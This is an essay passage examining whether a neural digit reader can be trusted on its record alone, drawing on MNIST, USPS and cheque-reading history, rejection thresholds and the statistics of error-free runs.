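# Trusting a neural network because it has worked: the argument from experience and the MNIST digit reader

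## The claim that good behaviour can earn trust, and the digit reader behind it

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Networks read handwriting, evaluate loans and help doctors to diagnose disease. Usually nobody, including the engineers who built it, can say in plain terms how a given network gets from its input to its answer, so researchers call it a black box. The field of explainable AI, or interpretability, tries to work out how such networks reach their answers. The alternative is to judge a network by its results without understanding how it works, as people do with most machines. Honegger (2018) remarks in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* that few of us want to know exactly how a refrigerator works.

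Ras, Xie and colleagues defended this alternative in the April 2020 version of *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide to the field for newcomers. They argued that trust in a deep network (one with many layers) comes from satisfactory testing or from experience. Trust from experience means that a user need not inspect a network as long as it gives the output the user expects for each input. Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Its skill on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, is "beyond question", so one may trust it to sort mail.

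### How a network learns to read digits

A classifier is a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, which for digits are the ten from 0 to 9. An MNIST image measures 28 by 28 pixels and enters the network as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result, commonly after replacing a negative result with zero. In symbols, a layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the constants. The next layer does the same to h. The last layer has ten units, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest value.

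The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. During training, a program runs labelled examples (images paired with the correct digit) through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over tens of thousands of images. A small digit reader with one layer of 800 units between the pixels and the outputs has about 635,000 weights. An engineer can print them all out and still not know how the network will classify an oddly drawn 7.

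A program with that many adjustable numbers can memorise a good deal, so correct answers on the training images prove little. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples, called the test set, out of training and use them afterwards to measure the network's accuracy, which is the share it gets right. They hope that accuracy on the test set indicates generalisation. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) say that a model generalises well if the rules it found in training apply to the new situations its users care about. They add that networks tend to generalise well when they have enough data, suitable built-in assumptions, and new inputs from the same distribution as the training set, meaning the same mix and character. They expect a model to work much worse when conditions change after deployment.

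MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its name is short for "modified NIST", after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose older collections supplied the digits. US Census Bureau field workers and high school students in Bethesda, Maryland, wrote them on sample forms, not envelopes. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups because they thought it unsuitable to train a program on the census workers' digits and then test it on the students'. They also scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the image, so each image shows a single digit at a standard size and position.

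A simple classifier that only weighs up the raw pixels misreads about 12 percent of the test images. The 800-unit network misreads 1.6 percent. A single convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, has reached an error rate of 0.25 percent, and a combination of three has reached 0.09 percent, or nine images in ten thousand. The phrase "beyond question" is therefore fair as a remark about MNIST.

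### The argument step by step

Getting from MNIST to the mail takes more steps than the example lets on. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A user may trust a network with a task, without inspecting it, as long as its input-output behaviour matches the user's expectations.
2. Networks read the digits in MNIST almost without error.
3. The digits in MNIST are a fair sample of the digits that a sorting machine meets on envelopes.
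4. Those digits, and the equipment that scans them, will stay much the same for as long as the machine is in use.
5. A high share of correct digits is all that the post office needs from the network.
6. Therefore a post office may trust such a network to sort mail without inspecting it.

Ras and colleagues state the general rule, the success on MNIST and the conclusion. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are a reconstruction, but the conclusion does not follow without something like them.

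Another problem is that the example is meant to illustrate trust from experience but contains no experience. A score on MNIST is a test result, so it belongs to "satisfactory testing", the other source of trust that the guide names. Experience would be a record of the network's right and wrong outputs in real use, such as a count of the letters it misdirected over a year. The general rule could still hold, since one could use a machine that has really sorted mail as the example instead, but the example as it stands doesn't support it.

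Ras and colleagues caution that test data can be biased, which makes a good score misleading, and that the data a network receives can drift after it goes into use. They therefore advise monitoring a system over time, including its internal processing as well as its outputs. I find that advice hard to reconcile with a rule that excuses the user from looking inside, unless someone else does the monitoring.

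The guide's introduction takes the opposite view, that a user can hardly come to trust a network without a satisfactory explanation of how it reached its recommendation. Its example is a medical system that predicts whether a patient has a terminal illness. The two passages are consistent only if some feature of the task, perhaps the harm an error would do, determines when a good record is enough.

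The journal version, *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022), omits the passage on experience. It goes straight from the introduction to methods of explanation and has no section on trust and related traits, although a sentence about fairness still refers to "the ethics trait discussed above". The introduction still includes the line that trust is hardly possible without explanation. Authors cut sections for many reasons, including length, so the omission is weak evidence that Ras, Xie and colleagues changed their minds.

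### When a task needs no explanation

Three years before the guide, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made a related but more careful argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They list postal code sorting, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that do not need explanations. They say a system may be exempt either because unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or because people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real applications, that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect.

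A system whose errors have only minor consequences is excused whatever its record, so an ad server can be mediocre and still need no explanation. Collision avoidance can qualify only through validation, because its errors kill people. Mail sorting partly qualifies on both grounds. Doshi-Velez and Kim mean validation "in real applications", which is a stricter demand than a high score on a collection of sample forms and requires a track record that the MNIST example lacks.

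They also explain why a good score alone does not qualify a system for the exemption. They argue that the need for explanation comes from an incomplete formulation of the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. A problem is incomplete when its formal statement leaves out something that matters, so no score computed from that statement can reflect it. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system such as a semi-autonomous car might fail. A lender may want a fair classifier without being able to write down all that fairness requires. A clinical system may aim to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment.

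By this standard, digit reading is about as complete as problems get. There are ten possible answers, and people agree on the right one for nearly every image. Sorting mail is a little less complete, since sending a letter to the wrong city is worse than having a clerk read it by hand, and accuracy alone doesn't measure that difference. Still, mail sorting is a much more complete problem than medicine, and this gives a reason for the guide's two attitudes to trust that the guide's own example does not.

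Mucsányi and colleagues accept the two grounds in general but object to the list of exempt systems because it doesn't consider who wants the explanation. The public may not care how a sorting machine works, but the engineers who maintain it may need explanations to debug it or uncover security risks. Honegger repeats the exemption for postal sorting but maintains that only interpretability makes it possible to debug and audit a model.

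I think this weakens the claim less than it first seems to, because the claim was about users and applied only while the network's behaviour matched expectations.

An engineer with a fault to repair is in a different position from a postmaster who wants to know whether to switch the machine on. Mucsányi and colleagues themselves observe that people typically ask for explanations when something doesn't work as expected. The objection does show that "no need to look inside" cannot hold for everyone involved, because a machine that nobody can repair will not keep its good record for long. Whether current methods of explanation help engineers much is a separate question. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, report mounting concern that much interpretability research has had little practical effect.

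Mucsányi and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on experience alone, using an analogy with central banking. A central bank influences prices by setting interest rates. Because new shocks keep arriving and the market's history is short, the bank cannot rely on past experience and has to know how the effects of its rates spread through the economy. The analogy is persuasive for networks that keep encountering new situations, but much less so for a digit reader, as long as next month's letters look like last month's.

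### What it means to trust a machine

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) say that a person trusts an AI model if they perceive it as trustworthy to some contract and accept vulnerability to its actions. A contract is any behaviour that the person counts on, and a model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. For a sorting machine, the contract might be to read the postcode correctly on 99 of every 100 letters that a particular office handles. Jacovi and Miller insist on making the contract explicit because a model may be able to keep one contract but not another.

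Even "the model is correct" is an imprecise contract. Suppose a classifier choosing between two classes is right half the time, and an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one kind of case and usually wrong about another. A user can now sensibly trust it on the first kind, though its accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust in correctness depends on whether users have access to the patterns that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a postmaster who knows only that a digit reader is 99 percent accurate doesn't know which envelopes it is likely to misread.

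Vulnerability matters as much as the contract. To accept it, a person must believe that a bad outcome is possible and that it would be unwelcome. Without both beliefs, there is no trust to measure. Jacovi and Miller applied this to seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language models. They sorted the datasets by how much effort the task takes a person and whether an error would do any harm, and found that the question of trust was meaningful for only two or three.

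In the mail example, if misreading a postcode did no harm, using the network would not amount to trusting it, and the example could not show how a network earns trust. Nor would a user be trusting the network if they took "beyond question" literally and saw no possibility of error. The example works best if a lost letter is a real nuisance and everyone knows that it can happen. But then minor consequences no longer justify using the machine, and the justification has to come mainly from evidence of its ability.

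Jacovi and Miller reserve "trust" for systems to which people attribute intentions, and call dependence on an object such as a stool "reliance". Few people attribute intentions to a sorting machine, so depending on one would usually count as reliance. The rest of their account still applies, because contracts and capabilities make sense for stools too. Reliance can also simply mean acting on a system's output without checking it, and a post office relies on its machine in that sense whatever anyone believes about the machine's intentions.

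On this account, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and Miller propose checking this by measuring how much people trust the model, changing how good it is, and measuring their trust again. If people trust the model only because of its polished interface, making its predictions worse will not change their trust, which was therefore unwarranted. Unwarranted trust can still turn out well if the model happens to be good, but that is luck, and the user would go on trusting the model if it got worse.

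A postmaster might trust a new machine because everybody knows that neural networks can read digits. If someone replaces the network inside with a worse one, the postmaster's trust stays the same because the general reputation of networks on MNIST hasn't changed, which means that the trust was unwarranted. If the trust came from this network's own test score, a worse network would have produced a lower score and less trust, at least at the time of the test. Trust based on a continuing record of experience, such as a count of misrouted letters, would also respond to damage that happens later.

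### What a good record assumes

Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic when a person understands the model's reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning, as with a doctor who supports a diagnosis with respectable studies. It is extrinsic when it rests on observed behaviour and evaluation, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. The guide's two sources of trust, testing and experience, are both extrinsic.

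According to Jacovi and Miller, data from actual use are the most realistic evidence, apart from changes over time, but nobody controls which cases turn up, and often no one has the correct answers, so people have to judge performance by some weaker signal. A test set comes with correct answers, and its makers can design it to probe a particular contract, but its mix of cases does not represent what the model will meet later. They also allow for trust by proxy, where people rely on the opinion of an expert who has examined the model, and this may be the most common kind of trust among people who post letters.

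Jacovi and Miller write that extrinsic trust "is, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". A user who chooses not to examine the network has to examine the evidence about it instead. Jacovi and Miller name three assumptions behind any evaluation by data, and each corresponds to part of the argument about mail.

- The data accurately represent their source: the labels are right, and the mix of cases was representative when someone collected them. Premise 2 needs the labels to be right. MNIST has at least four wrong ones, too few to matter here. Premise 3 needs the mix to be representative of mail, and sample forms filled in by census workers and students are not obviously that.
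- The source changes negligibly over time. This is premise 4. A change in the mix or character of inputs between the record and later use is called distribution shift, and a new scanner could bring one about as easily as a new style of handwriting.
- The measure represents the contract, so that a model passes if it can keep the contract and fails if it cannot. This is premise 5. MNIST scores count single digits, whereas a US postcode has at least five. If a network misreads 0.25 percent of digits and its errors are independent, it will get about 1.2 percent of five-digit codes wrong, or one letter in eighty.

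The list of assumptions leaves out how much experience is needed. Ten correct readings of ten typical envelopes could satisfy all three assumptions and still be very weak evidence about the next thousand.

Premise 1 differs from the other premises because it is about what counts as a good reason for reliance. A post office could collect a large, representative and up-to-date record that measures exactly what it cares about, and someone could still hold that no record of outputs justifies relying on a process that nobody understands. More data about envelopes would not settle that disagreement.

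## How machines that read postcodes and cheques are kept reliable

Post offices and banks have used machines to read handwriting since the 1990s, so the mail example can be compared with what happened in practice. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a neural network on digits from American mail, and banks later used that network's successors to read cheques. The US Postal Service (USPS) sorted handwritten letters with a different reader, developed by a university laboratory in Buffalo, New York. The records don't support the claim that the post office came to trust a digit network because it had worked on the mail.

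### One envelope's journey

When an envelope with the handwritten address "27 Elm Street, Buffalo NY 14214" reaches a processing plant, a camera photographs the front. Software converts the photograph to black ink on a white background and looks for the destination address, since there may also be a return address and a stamp. It then finds the postcode (the ZIP code, in the US), cuts it into five digits, and scales each one to a standard size. Finally, a classifier assigns a digit from 0 to 9 to each image.

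The ten scores behind that decision also measure confidence. A clear 4 produces one high score and nine low ones, while a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 produces two scores close together. If the confidence falls below a threshold the engineers have set, the machine rejects the case and leaves it to a person.

Reading the five digits perfectly would still not get the letter to Elm Street. *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, by Srihari and Setlur, explains that the machine has to work out a longer code, which adds four digits to the ZIP code to narrow down the area and two more to identify the delivery point. Few people write those extra digits, so the machine has to look the address up in the USPS directory. Srihari and Setlur worked at the Center of Excellence for Document Analysis and Recognition (CEDAR), the Buffalo laboratory behind the machine. Researchers there had noticed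 that the ZIP code and street number are the easiest parts of an address to read because they contain only numerals. Together they narrow the directory to a short list of streets, and the software then only has to choose the name that best matches the handwriting.

If exactly one address matches, the machine prints the full code as a barcode at the bottom of the envelope. If none matches, or several do, it sends the picture to a remote encoding centre, where a person types the address information. The centre returns the result to the plant that holds the letter, so the letter can stay on the automated line. After that, the sorting machines at each post office use the barcode, so one misreading at the start can misdirect the letter at every later stage. If the machine accepted the address, the carrier may be the first postal worker to look at the handwriting.

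### The network trained on Buffalo's mail

The Bell Labs researchers worked on only one step of this process, classifying digits that somebody else had already found and cut out. They used 9,298 handwritten digits from ZIP codes on letters that had passed through the Buffalo post office, training on 7,291 and keeping 2,007 for testing. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes their first network, which read 95 percent of the test digits correctly, according to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*.

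A second paper from the same group, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues' *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), came out in conference proceedings in 1990. It describes a network about a quarter of the size, with 2,578 adjustable numbers. The designers kept it small by using the same few filters across the whole image, since they reasoned that a stroke worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in another. They expected a network with fewer adjustable numbers to generalise better. They had therefore built a good deal of human understanding of shapes into the network before training began.

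This network misread 3.4 percent of a test set made up of the 2,007 handwritten digits and 700 printed ones. All of its errors, about 92, were on handwritten digits, so it misread 4.6 percent of those. Two people who tried the handwritten test set got 2.5 percent wrong on average.

Most of the mistakes began outside the network. Postal contractors had photographed the envelopes, located the codes and split them into digits, and Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of the errors to faulty splitting. Another quarter came from wrong labels. Some of the remaining images were ambiguous even to people, and in a few cases the network was wrong for no apparent reason. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a later comparison of methods, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues estimated that badly cut digits made up about 2 percent of the postal test set. For example, the upright stroke of a 7, cut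 off from its top, looks like a 1 with the wrong label, and no classifier can correct for that. MNIST consists of tidy single digits, so a network reading them almost never faces this problem.

Guinness World Records credits the 1989 result with paving the way for the system's widespread adoption in the early 1990s. If this means adoption for reading mail, it is hard to reconcile with Tech Monitor's report that USPS's computer readers could read only 2 percent of handwritten addresses in 1995. The Bell Labs group itself reported a demonstration machine, a personal computer with a video camera and a signal-processing board, which classified ten to twelve digits a second. The large-scale use on record came later, in banks.

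### Reading cheques with LeNet

The group called its later networks LeNet. One of them, LeNet-5, had about 60,000 adjustable numbers. By the mid-1990s, the group had built it into a system that reads the amount on a cheque.

The system first has to find the amount, which is hard on business cheques because they also carry a date, a cheque number and sometimes a printed upper limit. It keeps several candidate regions and several ways of cutting the ink in each into characters. LeNet-5 scores every piece from every cut. It also has a "rubbish" class for pieces that aren't characters, such as half a digit. Rules about what a valid amount looks like then remove impossible strings, and the system picks the best reading that remains. It can recover from a bad cut because the resulting pieces score poorly, whereas the 1989 network could use only the pieces that the contractors' software supplied.

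The system measures its confidence by comparing the winning reading of a cheque with all the rival readings, and it rejects the cheque if the winner does not stand out enough. A cheque also states its amount in words, which could have been used to check the numerals, but the designers left this check out at first to keep the system simple and fast.

In 1995 systems integrators ran an independent test in which the reader did better than other commercial products. NCR, a maker of bank equipment, built it into its cheque-reading machines, and several US banks used these from June 1996. The machines were soon reading millions of cheques a day. By one estimate, they read 20 million a day in 2001, about a tenth of all cheques in the US.

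This long record of use is the closest the history comes to the guide's idea of a digit network that people trust because it works. But the banks started using the machines before that record existed. At that point they had test results and a rule about which cheques the machine could decide by itself.

### Buying accuracy with human work

The banks considered an automatic reader worth buying once it could read half of all cheques correctly with errors on fewer than 1 percent. Human operators would deal with the cheques it rejected. Le Cun and colleagues had likewise pointed out that users of a mail-reading machine care less about its raw error rate than about how many cases it must reject to reach a given accuracy.

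Let c be the confidence score for an input and t the threshold. Two quantities then describe how the machine performs at that threshold:

- The rejection rate, R(t), is the share of all inputs with c below t.
- The error rate, E(t), is the share of all inputs with c at or above t for which the machine's answer is wrong.

The machine reads the remaining share, 1 − R(t) − E(t), correctly without help. Raising t never lowers R(t) or raises E(t), because it only moves cases from the machine to people. Some researchers instead quote the share of wrong answers among accepted cases, which is E(t) divided by 1 − R(t). At low rejection rates the two figures are close.

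How well rejecting low-confidence digits works depends on whether wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Rejecting 9 percent of the digits removed about 80 percent of the 1989 network's errors. If the scores had been unrelated to correctness, it would have removed only about 9 percent. The network accepted a digit only if the highest score was high enough, the second highest was low enough, and the gap between them was wide enough.

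| Reader and test | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 network, handwritten mail digits, every digit accepted | 0% | about 4.6% |
| 1989 network, handwritten mail digits, doubtful ones rejected | 9% | 1% |
| Older Bell Labs cheque reader, 646 printed business cheques | 31% | 1% |
| LeNet-5 cheque reader, the same 646 cheques | 17% | 1% |

In the mail test, handing 9 percent of the 2,007 digits, or about 181, to people would have prevented roughly 74 errors. People would have read about five digits for every two errors they prevented, and the network had read the other three correctly. The cheque rows show that a better recogniser reduces a bank's manual work. Both readers had the same 1 percent error rate because the engineers could set the threshold to hold it there, but the better one sent far fewer cheques to the operators.

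If errors are again treated as independent, the 1989 network without rejection would misread about 21 percent of five-digit codes. With rejection, about 5 percent of the codes it accepted would be wrong, and it would send 38 percent of all codes to a person, since one doubtful digit is enough to reject a whole code. These figures are only rough, because real errors cluster when a careless writer forms several digits badly. The figures with rejection are probably also too optimistic. Le Cun and colleagues point out that they chose the thresholds using the test digits themselves, and the same thresholds might do worse on new mail.

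The best threshold depends on costs. According to WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually*, sorting 1,000 letters in the early 2000s cost more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine, a difference of about five cents a letter. Suppose a misdirected letter costs d, a person never errs, and the machine's answer is right with probability p. The machine's answer is then worth accepting when (1 − p) × d is less than five cents. If a misdirected letter costs a dollar, the machine should answer when it is more than 95 percent likely to be right; if it costs five dollars, the threshold rises to 99 percent. The same network can therefore be fit to decide one letter alone but not another, and it can become unfit for both if errors become more harmful, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

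### The Postal Service's own reader

CEDAR's address reader was first used in Tampa, Florida, in 1996. It sorted only about a tenth of the handwritten mail there, but USPS considered it a success because the volume was enormous and people had previously read all of it. A later version sorted 45 percent with an error rate of 2 percent. SRI's *Postal address recognition* describes another system for USPS, with separate modules for locating the address, recognising words, reading characters and searching the directory.

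Srihari and Setlur report that the share of letters for which USPS's computers could find a code rose from 35 percent in 1996 to 90 percent in 2004. Over the same years, the number of letters people had to key in fell from 24 billion a year to 6 billion, and encoding centres fell from a peak of 55 to 15. Tech Monitor gives separate figures from after the early upgrades of 86 percent for handwritten addresses and 93 percent for printed ones.

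USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (April 2024) gives the latest official figures. One centre remains, in Salt Lake City. It receives about 2.3 million images a day and has more than 730 employees. About 99 percent of addresses are now machine-readable, compared with fewer than half in the 1990s.

That 99 percent is a read rate, the share of addresses for which the machines produce an answer, right or wrong. USPS could raise it to 100 percent by setting the threshold to zero. Part of the rise also comes from changes in the mail, since USPS mentions a big decline in handwritten letters alongside the better technology. Error rates are more useful for judging the machines by their record, but they are much harder to find, and the 2 percent for CEDAR's earlier version is a rare exception.

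The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, reported that keyers handled an average of 879 images an hour, or about one every four seconds. At that speed, 2.3 million images a day take about 2,600 hours of work. The keyers get the addresses that the machines cannot resolve: those with parts in the wrong order, lines that break in the middle of a street number, or handwriting in which an N could be an R. One envelope was addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station, next to the drugstore. It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the post office for that code, hoping somebody there would know the house.

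### What catches a wrong answer

Four safeguards stand between a misread digit and a lost letter, and each has its own blind spot.

The directory catches misreadings that produce an address that doesn't exist. If the machine takes 14214 for 14219, and there is no 27 Elm Street in 14219, it finds no match and a person looks at the envelope. If the machine misreads 5 percent of codes and one misreading in ten fits a real address, only 0.5 percent of letters get a wrong code. The directory doesn't catch those misreadings, or others that fit, such as 21 Elm Street for 27, and it may be out of date. It also can't always choose between real addresses. Srihari and Setlur describe a letter to 123 Main St. in a town that has both a north and a south Main Street. USPS planned to try a commercial database that includes residents' names, so that the machine could use the name on the envelope to choose.

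Keying catches cases where the machine has low confidence or finds no match. The people doing it can use knowledge that the software lacks, as the letter to the yellow house shows. But they see only what the machine rejects, so a confident mistake that matches a real address never reaches them. Working at four seconds an image, they also make mistakes, and USPS tests their speed and accuracy twice a week.

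Acceptance tests are meant to catch a poor reader before it handles any mail. In *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju proposed a way to test new versions of the handwriting reader. They would collect a million images of handwritten envelopes from at least 120 of the 251 sites that used the computer readers, and have people establish the right code for 100,000 of them. Two people would read each image independently, and a third would settle any disagreement. The test would measure how often the system gave a code and how often that code was wrong. This is a far more demanding test than MNIST, because the images come from the mail the machine will sort and the system is scored on the whole address code.

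This way of testing still has weaknesses. Addresses change, so a code that is right under this year's directory may be wrong under last year's, and Lawson and colleagues insist that the testers and the machine use the same version. To save time, CEDAR also let its own address reader suggest a code, which a person then confirmed or corrected. A person in a hurry may accept a plausible mistake, which would make the reader's error rate look lower than it is. CEDAR had an interest in the result because it had developed the system, although USPS paid for the work and a USPS employee was among the authors. Finally, a test made in advance cannot detect a scanner that later goes out of adjustment.

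The last safeguard is the handwritten address, which stays on the envelope. A carrier who finds a letter for another street in the bundle can see that the barcode is wrong, and so can a resident who gets a neighbour's post. This catches errors that all the earlier checks missed, but only if someone reads the address and sends the letter on.

Lost mail is also a poor source of statistics. Bureaucracy Times' *USPS Said Its Lost-Mail Center Returned 39% of Packages* (2026) reports an inspector general's audit of the Atlanta centre that handles undeliverable packages. Managers had reported returning about 39 percent of packages to customers, but they had counted only the 607,233 they considered eligible for return, out of roughly 36 million that arrived. The true share of all arrivals was below 1 percent. A spreadsheet formula had also been counting some returns twice, unnoticed, since 2016.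 The audit is evidence that a postal service can be badly mistaken for years about what happens to mail that goes astray. It is not evidence about misread addresses, because it covered packages, many of which commercial shippers had refused to take back. But a postmaster who judged a sorting machine by the complaints and returns that reach the office would be relying on the same kind of records.

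### What the post office relied on

The history supports the guide's conclusion better than it supports the guide's argument. None of the four safeguards requires anyone to look inside a network, so a post office can evidently run a reader for decades without explaining how it works internally. The checks by directory, keyers, testers and carriers all compare an output with something outside the machine, and the test plan of Lawson and colleagues includes no step for explaining how the reader reached a code. Even the Bell Labs researchers, who did want to know why their network failed, found most of the causes by looking at the misread images.

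Without the threshold and the directory, the 1989 network gets about a fifth of ZIP codes wrong, so the system did not become reliable by trusting a digit network that had behaved well. Within the system, the network has an easier contract to keep, in Jacovi and Miller's sense of a behaviour that people count on. It can leave some digits unread as long as it is nearly always right when its score is high, and other parts of the system deal with many of the exceptions. The published tests give fair evidence that digit readers can do this on the kind of mail or cheques they were tested on, but no evidence that a network could do the whole job of sorting alone.

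Experience did affect how quickly USPS extended the machines' share of the work. The reader began with a tenth of the handwritten mail at one site, and USPS closed the keying centres over about fifteen years as the read rate rose. At each stage, the people who had been doing the work were still there to handle whatever the machine rejected. This is a sensible way to build up a record, and anyone who introduces a black box gradually can do the same. The other safeguards are harder to copy. USPS has a list of nearly every valid answer, and each letter carries the correct answer in the sender's handwriting. A lender has no list of the applicants who will repay, and if the network wrongly rejects someone, there is no loan whose repayment could reveal the mistake.

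## How much a run of correct answers shows

The directory, the keyers and the address on the envelope limit the harm a misreading can do, but a postmaster who wants to know how often the network misreads still has to count. "It has always worked" could describe ten letters or ten million. From the number of letters read without a mistake, the postmaster can calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible.

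Counting right and wrong answers is almost the only way to assess a neural network. In the 1990s, Nabney, Paven and colleagues worked with Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses safety, to draw up guidelines for certifying networks. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, they concluded that the assessment has to be statistical, because people find a network's weights much harder to interpret than the source code of an ordinary program. They thought this might be an advantage, since safety cases usually set limits on the probability of failure.

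### The assumption behind the numbers

The calculation assumes that past and future cases are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same source, each independently of the others. It is as if a huge drum held every envelope the machine could be given, and somebody spun it and took out one envelope at a time, both for the record and for later use. The machine misreads a fixed but unknown share, p, of the envelopes in the drum.

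Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gave an example of what can happen otherwise. A chicken expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, but one day he wrings its neck instead. If he had fed it for 1,000 days, the formula below would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of his visits end badly. The arithmetic would be right, but if the man was fattening the chicken for the table, its last day did not come out of the same drum as the others, and each feeding brought that day closer. Russell's moral was that the chicken needed "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". It needed to know why the man was feeding it, which it could not have learned from any number of meals.

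The source of cases can also change less drastically. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), for instance, treats autumn and winter driving as a different source from spring and summer driving. For now, we assume the source stays the same.

### A record without errors

Suppose a machine has read n items and got them all right. If its true error rate is p, each item had a probability of 1 − p of coming out right, and the whole run had a probability of (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. For 95 percent confidence, find the p at which a clean run would have been only 5 percent likely:

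(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

Ten correctly read envelopes are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 percent. A thousand correct answers in a row support only the claim that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent. To show that a machine errs less than once in a million, a tester needs about three million correct answers in a row.

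The 0.3 percent bound is an upper limit on the machine's error rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 letters are too few to tell. Dividing errors by cases would give an estimate of zero, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that this is likely to be optimistic.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 percent means that if the true error rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5 percent chance. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound. Suppose a manufacturer makes only bad machines, each of which misreads 0.4 percent of letters. About 1.8 percent of them will still read 1,000 letters without an error, and all of those will have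 a true error rate above the bound.

### A record with some errors

Digit readers make mistakes, so a more realistic record might show 30 errors in 10,000 digits, an estimated error rate of 0.3 percent. In another 10,000 digits, the number of errors would vary by chance, typically by about the square root of 30, or 5.5. Adding and subtracting about twice that amount gives a 95 percent interval of 19 to 41 errors, or roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent. An exact calculation gives 0.20 to 0.43 percent. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many digits.

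The MNIST scores have the same uncertainty. The best result mentioned earlier, nine errors in 10,000 test images, is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about one in 2,400 images to one in 600. The result is still excellent, but much less precise than "0.09 percent" suggests.

The first few errors each add substantially to the number of readings needed to support a given error rate. With one error in the record, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. If a machine misreads one of its first 1,000 letters, it needs about 580 more correct readings before its record supports an error rate below 0.3 percent.

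### From digits to letters

If the machine misreads 0.3 percent of digits and the errors are independent, it gets a whole five-digit code right with probability 0.997^5, or 98.5 percent. It misreads about 1.5 percent of codes, or 15,000 in a million letters, before the directory or a carrier catches any of them. The interval of 0.20 to 0.43 percent per digit corresponds to about 10,000 to 21,000 misread codes per million letters.

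Real errors tend to cluster in the codes of careless writers, which reduces the number of letters with a misread code. If misread digits always came five to a code, only 0.3 percent of codes would be wrong, or 3,000 in a million. If no code contained more than one, 1.5 percent would be wrong. Assuming that errors are independent therefore gives very nearly the worst case.

Clustered errors make the record weaker evidence. Ten thousand digits come from only 2,000 letters. If ten careless writers accounted for the 30 errors, with three misread digits each, there were only ten independent events, and the interval widens to roughly 0.14–0.55 percent per digit. A post office can avoid most of this problem by drawing letters at random and counting wrong codes instead of wrong digits.

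### When a clean record is too good

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why failures cluster in other systems. A vehicle may drive into difficult conditions and stay in them for a while. One failure may corrupt a program's internal state and cause more. In a sorting machine, a smear on the camera lens might similarly spoil the image of every letter until somebody wipes it off.

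Salako and Zhao's model has two unknowns: the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another, λ. The cases are independent if λ equals x, and failures come in bursts if λ is larger. Salako and Zhao then ask how much confidence an assessor can justify under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit the assessor's prior beliefs.

In one example, an assessor starts out 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Each success adds confidence if the assessor is sure that the cases are independent, but with even a slight suspicion that failures cluster, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though the system never fails.

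A very long run without a failure can be a reason to doubt the test. A digit reader that misreads one handwritten envelope in 100,000 has only about one chance in 22,000 of reading a million without a mistake. A postmaster who hears of such a run has to take other explanations seriously. The envelopes may have been too easy to read, or whoever checked the answers may have missed the mistakes. An isolated failure can help, since it shows that the test can make the system fail and that the checker can notice.

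### Forecasting the next thousand

The rule of three bounds the error rate p, but a user may prefer a forecast. Bayesian statistics provides one by treating p as uncertain. The user starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the record began, and updates it with the record.

The simplest prior is uniform, with every error rate p from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible. After n successes, the probability that the next m cases will all succeed is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n. These averages are 1/(n + m + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so the probability is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

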